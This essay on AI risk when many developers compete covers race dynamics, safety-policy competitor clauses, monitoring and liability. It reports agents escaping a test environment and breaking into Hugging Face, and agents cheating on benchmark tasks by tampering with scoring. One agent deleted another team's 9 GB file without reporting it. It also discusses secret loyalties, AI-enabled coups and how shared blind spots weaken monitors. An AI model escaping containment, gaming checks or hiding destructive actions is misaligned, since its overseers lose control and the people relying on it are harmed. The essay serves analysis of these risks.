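At the leads measured in 2026, the first developer would finish the advance before the second one started only if the advance took less than two months. An American developer would have about seven months before the best Chinese developer started. A longer advance would give rivals time to copy methods and governments time to intervene, but it wouldn't rule out dominance, because an early start could still lead to a growing gap in capability.

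Computing power matters more here than sales. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. These estimates are reassuring about secret projects under an agreement, but they don't apply to a leading developer with a large share of the world's chips and no agreement to restrain it.

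AI could also be dangerous even if no single actor wins. Compared with some other writing on AI risk, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) focuses less on one actor dominating the world and more on AI systems that themselves seek power. If many developers deploy such systems, controlling the leader's models won't be enough to prevent the danger.

### The danger of a single leader

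A plan that gives one organisation the power to stop everyone else also gives that power to whoever controls the organisation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risks. First, coups have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that obey a single leader could replace many of them. Second, someone inside a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the government or the army then adopts. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

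Of these risks, exclusive access depends most on the size of the lead. With a rival less than two months behind, exclusive access wouldn't last long unless the leader acted quickly. A single project would make it last, and a decisive strategic advantage could make it permanent. The objection is therefore much stronger against those two strategies than against a short pause by a company that still has competitors.

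Concentrated power and misaligned AI can make each other worse, which weakens the common reply that concentrating power is worthwhile because misaligned AI is the greater danger. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter points out that someone attempting a coup would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

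Defenders of a single project can also argue that each additional project adds another chance of losing control of an AI. How much this matters depends on whether other developers could contain a failure. Suppose each project independently has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. If any such failure is fatal, five projects carry a 41% risk (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% for one. But if any project that kept control could stop the AI that escaped, all five would have to fail, a chance of 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). A single project would still carry a 10% risk, because no other project could stop its AI. Real developers use similar methods, so their failures would often coincide, which would bring both figures for five projects closer to 10%. Racing could also make each project less careful and push its risk above 10%.

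Some safeguards would work with one developer or many. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders so that no small group has sole access. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would be impossible if there were only one project.

Spreading capabilities widely has its own dangers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos will reach other developers and eventually open-weight models. A smaller group of people could then disrupt critical infrastructure during a political crisis. Having two or three leading developers instead of one would still leave power concentrated. Kokotajlo objects to an oligopoly for much the same reason as a monopoly, because a few chief executives could end up controlling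 most of the world's AI workforce.

Kokotajlo's alternative, Plan A, is to let companies in many countries catch up with the leader while an agreement stops frontier AI from advancing. By the mid-2030s in the *AI 2040* scenario, AI has "sort of commoditised", with many equivalent products competing for customers and public information about how developers trained them. *AI 2040* gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

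## Alignment strategies that must hold across many developers

A safety plan for a market with many developers has to work even for the least careful of them. It also has to work under competition, because a developer that tests a model for three months can lose customers to one that tests for three weeks.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first advanced AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

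A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what they know:

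| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, even its own** | μ / *en* | 1 − μ / *en* |
| **Only its own capability, *x*** | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| **Everyone's capability** | Δ / *e* for the top team | 1 − μ / [*e*(*n* + 1)] |

Δ is the top team's margin over the second team. Safety can't go above 1, so the formulas for the chance of disaster hold only while μ is below *en* in the first case, *en* − *e* + 1 in the second, and *e* in the third. Above those limits, the chance of disaster is zero in the first case, (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / [(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] in the second, and the formula in the table plus (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / [*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] in the third.

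Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and both know that team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by setting its own just below 0.2. B would do so because it prefers a nearly 20% chance of success to letting A win. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where B could win only by taking no precautions, and A builds the AI with a 70% chance of disaster. If A's lead in capability had been 0.6 instead of 0.3, it could have chosen a safety level of 0.6.

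Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have, with μ at 1.5, gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| **Only its own** | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| **Everyone's** | 52% | 75% | 30% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

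Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous too, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own, as in the last column.

### How well the race model fits the market

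OpenAI's experience in August 2026 supports the assumption that safety measures slow development. In July, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

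*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the 20% as a general computing overhead, but monitoring would add less than that to OpenAI's total computing bill. For example, if the monitored work used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 5%.

The top two developers were less than two months apart in September 2026, which resembles the model's dangerous case of a small Δ. Benchmarks also give developers a good idea of each other's released models, but not of unreleased ones. Yet OpenAI paused for two weeks with a close rival behind it. This is some evidence against the model's bleakest predictions, but the pause was short, and a public break-in also gave OpenAI legal and reputational reasons to act.

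The winner-takes-all assumption fits today's market badly. New leaders on Epoch AI's capabilities index have held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars a quarter. A developer in second place can soon take the lead, so it has less to gain from one reckless release. The assumption is more plausible for a final advance to superintelligence that leaves rivals no time to catch up.

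Two other assumptions probably make the model too optimistic. It includes only the winner's precautions, although a developer in fifth place can also build something dangerous. It also assumes that each team expects to bear all the harm from a disaster it causes, while a real company can lose at most what it is worth.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies with terms that depend on what their rivals do. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had no such escape clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the promise not to train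 or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks at an acceptable level.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company won't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

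Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will** | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
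| **Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument** | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| **A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Based on the 2026 evidence, this is the most likely case. Since April, the policy has said that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and the current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but both wordings leave the decision to the company.

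OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The danger is that one weak release could justify a second developer's adjustment, which could then justify a third developer's. OpenAI's conditions would slow this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

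OpenAI's most visible change in 2026 was to tighten its safety practices. In August it began rewriting its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May it had published a separate framework that ties its practices to California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Laws like these limit how far competition can lower standards, because a developer can't excuse breaking them by pointing to a rival.

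GovAI describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so Anthropic's change to its own framework in February may matter beyond the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises.

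### The least careful developer

If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a serious failure, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each developer has an independent 2% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten. Developers are unlikely to have equal risks, though. If nine each have a 1% risk and the tenth has a 20% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 27%. Eliminating the risk from the nine would lower it only to 20%, while cutting the tenth's risk to 1% would lower it to less than 10%.

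Models from different vendors behave very differently on at least one safety test. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file of about 9 GB that another team was using, and didn't report it.

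| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI)** | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic)** | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic)** | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon (Google)** | 8.0% |
| **Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI)** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google)** | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But Google's two models differed by nearly 55 points, so the vendor is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

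A few runs could account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 4.1% and 50.9%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. But its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, the company with the best score, in 2024. Another tester might define cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute counts actions that break explicit rules or go outside the permitted scope. Its automated monitor can miss some of these actions, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

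Cheating on a task is far less serious than causing a catastrophe. It still matters for alignment, partly because models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to August 2026 research from Anthropic that InternetUA also describes.

The overall rate of cheating also depends on how often people use each model. If 90% of tasks go to a model that cheats on 0.8% of them and 10% go to one that cheats on half, the second model accounts for 87% of the cheating.

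### Whether buyers reward safety

Competition should do more to prevent AI failures that hurt paying customers than failures that hurt other people. A company that pays for an agent has a reason to change vendor if the agent deletes an employee's files. But when a model helps someone design a weapon, the people hurt never bought the model, and the vendor's other customers may never hear about it.

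The sales evidence is mixed even for the first kind. Anthropic and OpenAI earn the most from businesses and had the lowest cheating rates, but their models are also among the most capable, and most respondents in Menlo's survey chose models for performance. Much of OpenRouter's traffic has moved to cheap open-weight models from Nvidia and Chinese developers, and some of those developers' models did badly on Gray Swan's test. Their customers may have accepted the risk to save money, or may not have known about it, since the tracker didn't exist until December. A better test would offer buyers the same model with and without a safeguard, at different prices.

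Some buyers leave vendors over restrictions, as the US Defense Department did when it dropped Claude over Anthropic's contract terms. Enforcing rules probably also loses a vendor sales, since Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its usage policies.

Even a customer that cares about safety may stop checking for faults if it can't easily leave. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor expects to pay a penalty only when harm occurs and someone has evidence of it. Monitoring is worth the customer's money only if it can use what it finds, and lock-in weakens that ability:

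effective recourse = δ / (1 + *s*)

Here δ is the fraction of its loss that a customer with evidence of harm could recover if it had no switching costs, and *s* is the switching cost. A locked-in customer monitors less, which makes evidence of harm rarer and penalties less likely, so the vendor spends less on prevention. The vendor still meets the formal audit requirements, because it would otherwise lose the sale, but it has no reason to exceed them.

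In the paper's worked example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing:

| | Switching cost | Independent audits | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong lock-in** | 9 | No | 37% |
| **Weaker lock-in** | 1 | No | 27% |
| **Weaker lock-in with strong audits** | 1 | Yes | 0% |

Audits make the larger difference. In this example, strong enough audits prevent all harm whatever the switching cost, because the evidence they produce doesn't depend on the vendor or the customer. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to any market. They also warn that audits can become a formality if the auditor lacks access or independence.

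The model has only one vendor, which never loses sales because its product caused harm, so it leaves out the most direct way competition could reward safety. It fits a company that depends on one vendor's hosted agents better than one whose gateway can quickly switch work to another vendor.

### Common standards and outside testing

A standard that binds every developer removes much of the penalty for being careful. If only one developer spends an extra 20% on monitoring, its rivals can undercut its prices, but if every developer does, their relative positions barely change.

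By late 2026, the leading AI companies were asking for something like a coordinated slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The statement describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said development needed to slow (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Altman also hinted at a pact between AI companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

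A voluntary pact would do little by itself to reduce risk if the least careful developers stayed out, because they account for much of that risk. Its members could still develop tests and reporting rules that governments later make compulsory.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for common measurements, incident reporting and a way to fit national and international standards together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November, proposes limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the essay does not specify where the first threshold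 lies or what evidence would be sufficient. Someone would also need the authority to stop a developer that fails a check.

OpenAI is publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It hopes this will help the industry agree on when a model has reached a threshold. In the race model, however, publishing capabilities without a binding agreement tends to increase the danger, because developers can see how close their rivals are. Publishing information about safeguards doesn't have that drawback. Outside testers could check both capabilities and safeguards, and publish mainly what they find about safeguards.

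### Rules triggered by training compute

Regulators need a way to decide which developers a rule covers before anyone has tested their models. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because developers can estimate it in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

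DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek built R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, on this model. GPT-4.5 used about 115 times as much computation, exceeding both thresholds. The European Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold, but it must first identify them.

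The thresholds cover far fewer developers than the market contains. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, and the largest developers had each made several. Probably only one to two dozen developers had therefore made a model that large, compared with the 85 developers that had appeared on OpenRouter by December. California's revenue test narrows the group further. A small group is easier to supervise, and most of the developers left out make models far behind the frontier.

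A fixed compute threshold gets less useful as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Developers below the threshold could then build models that only the largest developers could build before. Lowering the threshold would cover these developers, but it would also cover many harmless models. A rule could instead use compute to decide whose models must be tested, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

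### Liability

A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it even if no customer or regulator is watching closely. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability tied directly to harm works even when the vendor controls most of the evidence. Existing law ties liability to harm less directly. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and don't require proof of fault, but a victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

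Liability works best when the harm is moderate and the company responsible can afford to pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million to eliminate the risk. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer would charge a careless developer more, but few insurers could cover the worst cases.

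Markets with many developers make this problem worse, because newer and smaller developers have less to lose. These markets also make it harder to assign blame when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it, a third hosts it, and a fourth builds the agent that does the damage.

### Shared safety research and published weights

A developer that gives away a good safety method lowers the cost of safety for other developers. Rivals will probably adopt the method if it costs them little. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards applies only when it can do so at a similar or lower cost, and a developer less interested in safety would presumably adopt them only at an even lower cost.

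Rivals would need both automated systems and staff to copy OpenAI's new monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI plans to publish more details. A small developer could reuse the design, but it would still need the staff and roughly 20% more computing power for the work it monitors.

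Sharing safety methods can also speed up the race among developers, because a method that makes agents more reliable also makes them more useful.

Monitoring by the developer can't prevent misuse of a model whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it if a tester later finds a dangerous ability. The strongest measures therefore come before release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or have testers fine-tune the model for misuse to see what a determined criminal could get from it. The developer can also offer the model through an API for some months before publishing the weights.

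Rules can still apply to hosts after a model's weights are released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security duties for inference providers and deployers as well as developers. These duties would affect many users of the largest open-weight models. For example, most people don't have enough hardware to run Kimi K3, so they have to use a host. Smaller models can run on a private server, where no host can monitor them.

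The remaining option is to prepare for the model's arrival. The UK institute estimated in August that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. During that time, which OpenAI calls a "defender's window", defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers have free access to similar tools. The same delay gives less protection against biological weapons, because a country can't update people's immune systems the way it updates software.

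### Whether developers can check one another

Some people think AI is safer with many developers. Companies have a commercial reason to find and publicise their rivals' faults, and customers can use one vendor's model to monitor another's. OpenAI argues in its November essay that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. That is a good argument against depending on one company, but it doesn't show that competition makes accidents less likely.

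In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. But both companies had to agree to the tests, and a careless developer would be the least likely to do so.

Using one model to check another works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as capabilities rose, and that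 models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

Similar training data probably explains part of this, and distillation could add to it by passing one model's faults to another. Shared faults can make monitoring less effective. For example, if an agent does something dangerous in 2% of its tasks, a monitor that misses 10% of those actions would let 0.2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If the monitor shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60%, that rises to 1.2%.

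Both studies used older models and tested mostly for wrong answers, so their results may not apply to deliberate misbehaviour. Gray Swan's results suggest that the tendency to cheat, at least, varies widely. A customer would do better to choose a monitor that has caught the agent's failures in tests than to assume a different vendor's model will catch them.

### Harm without a single culprit

Even if every developer made a model that does what its user wants, the combined result could still be a disaster. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies gradually replace their managers with AI. Those that keep people in charge decide more slowly and lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until people can no longer follow what they produce or why. These companies keep growing and eventually use up resources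 people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

No company in the story intends this, and shutting one down wouldn't help, because another would take over its customers. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it continues regardless of which companies or AI systems take part.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, but one that gets most of it from a few AI companies has more reason to please those companies. People could lose influence in small steps without any AI seizing power, and changes in one institution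 could speed up changes in the others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour them.

Both accounts are arguments about the future, with little direct evidence so far. The main objection is that well-aligned AI systems would warn their owners of the danger and help them agree on a solution. Shareholders could still replace a board, and voters could tax automated companies or restrict what they do. That would work if people acted while they still had the power. But understanding a problem doesn't remove the pressure to keep competing, as the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged about their own companies.
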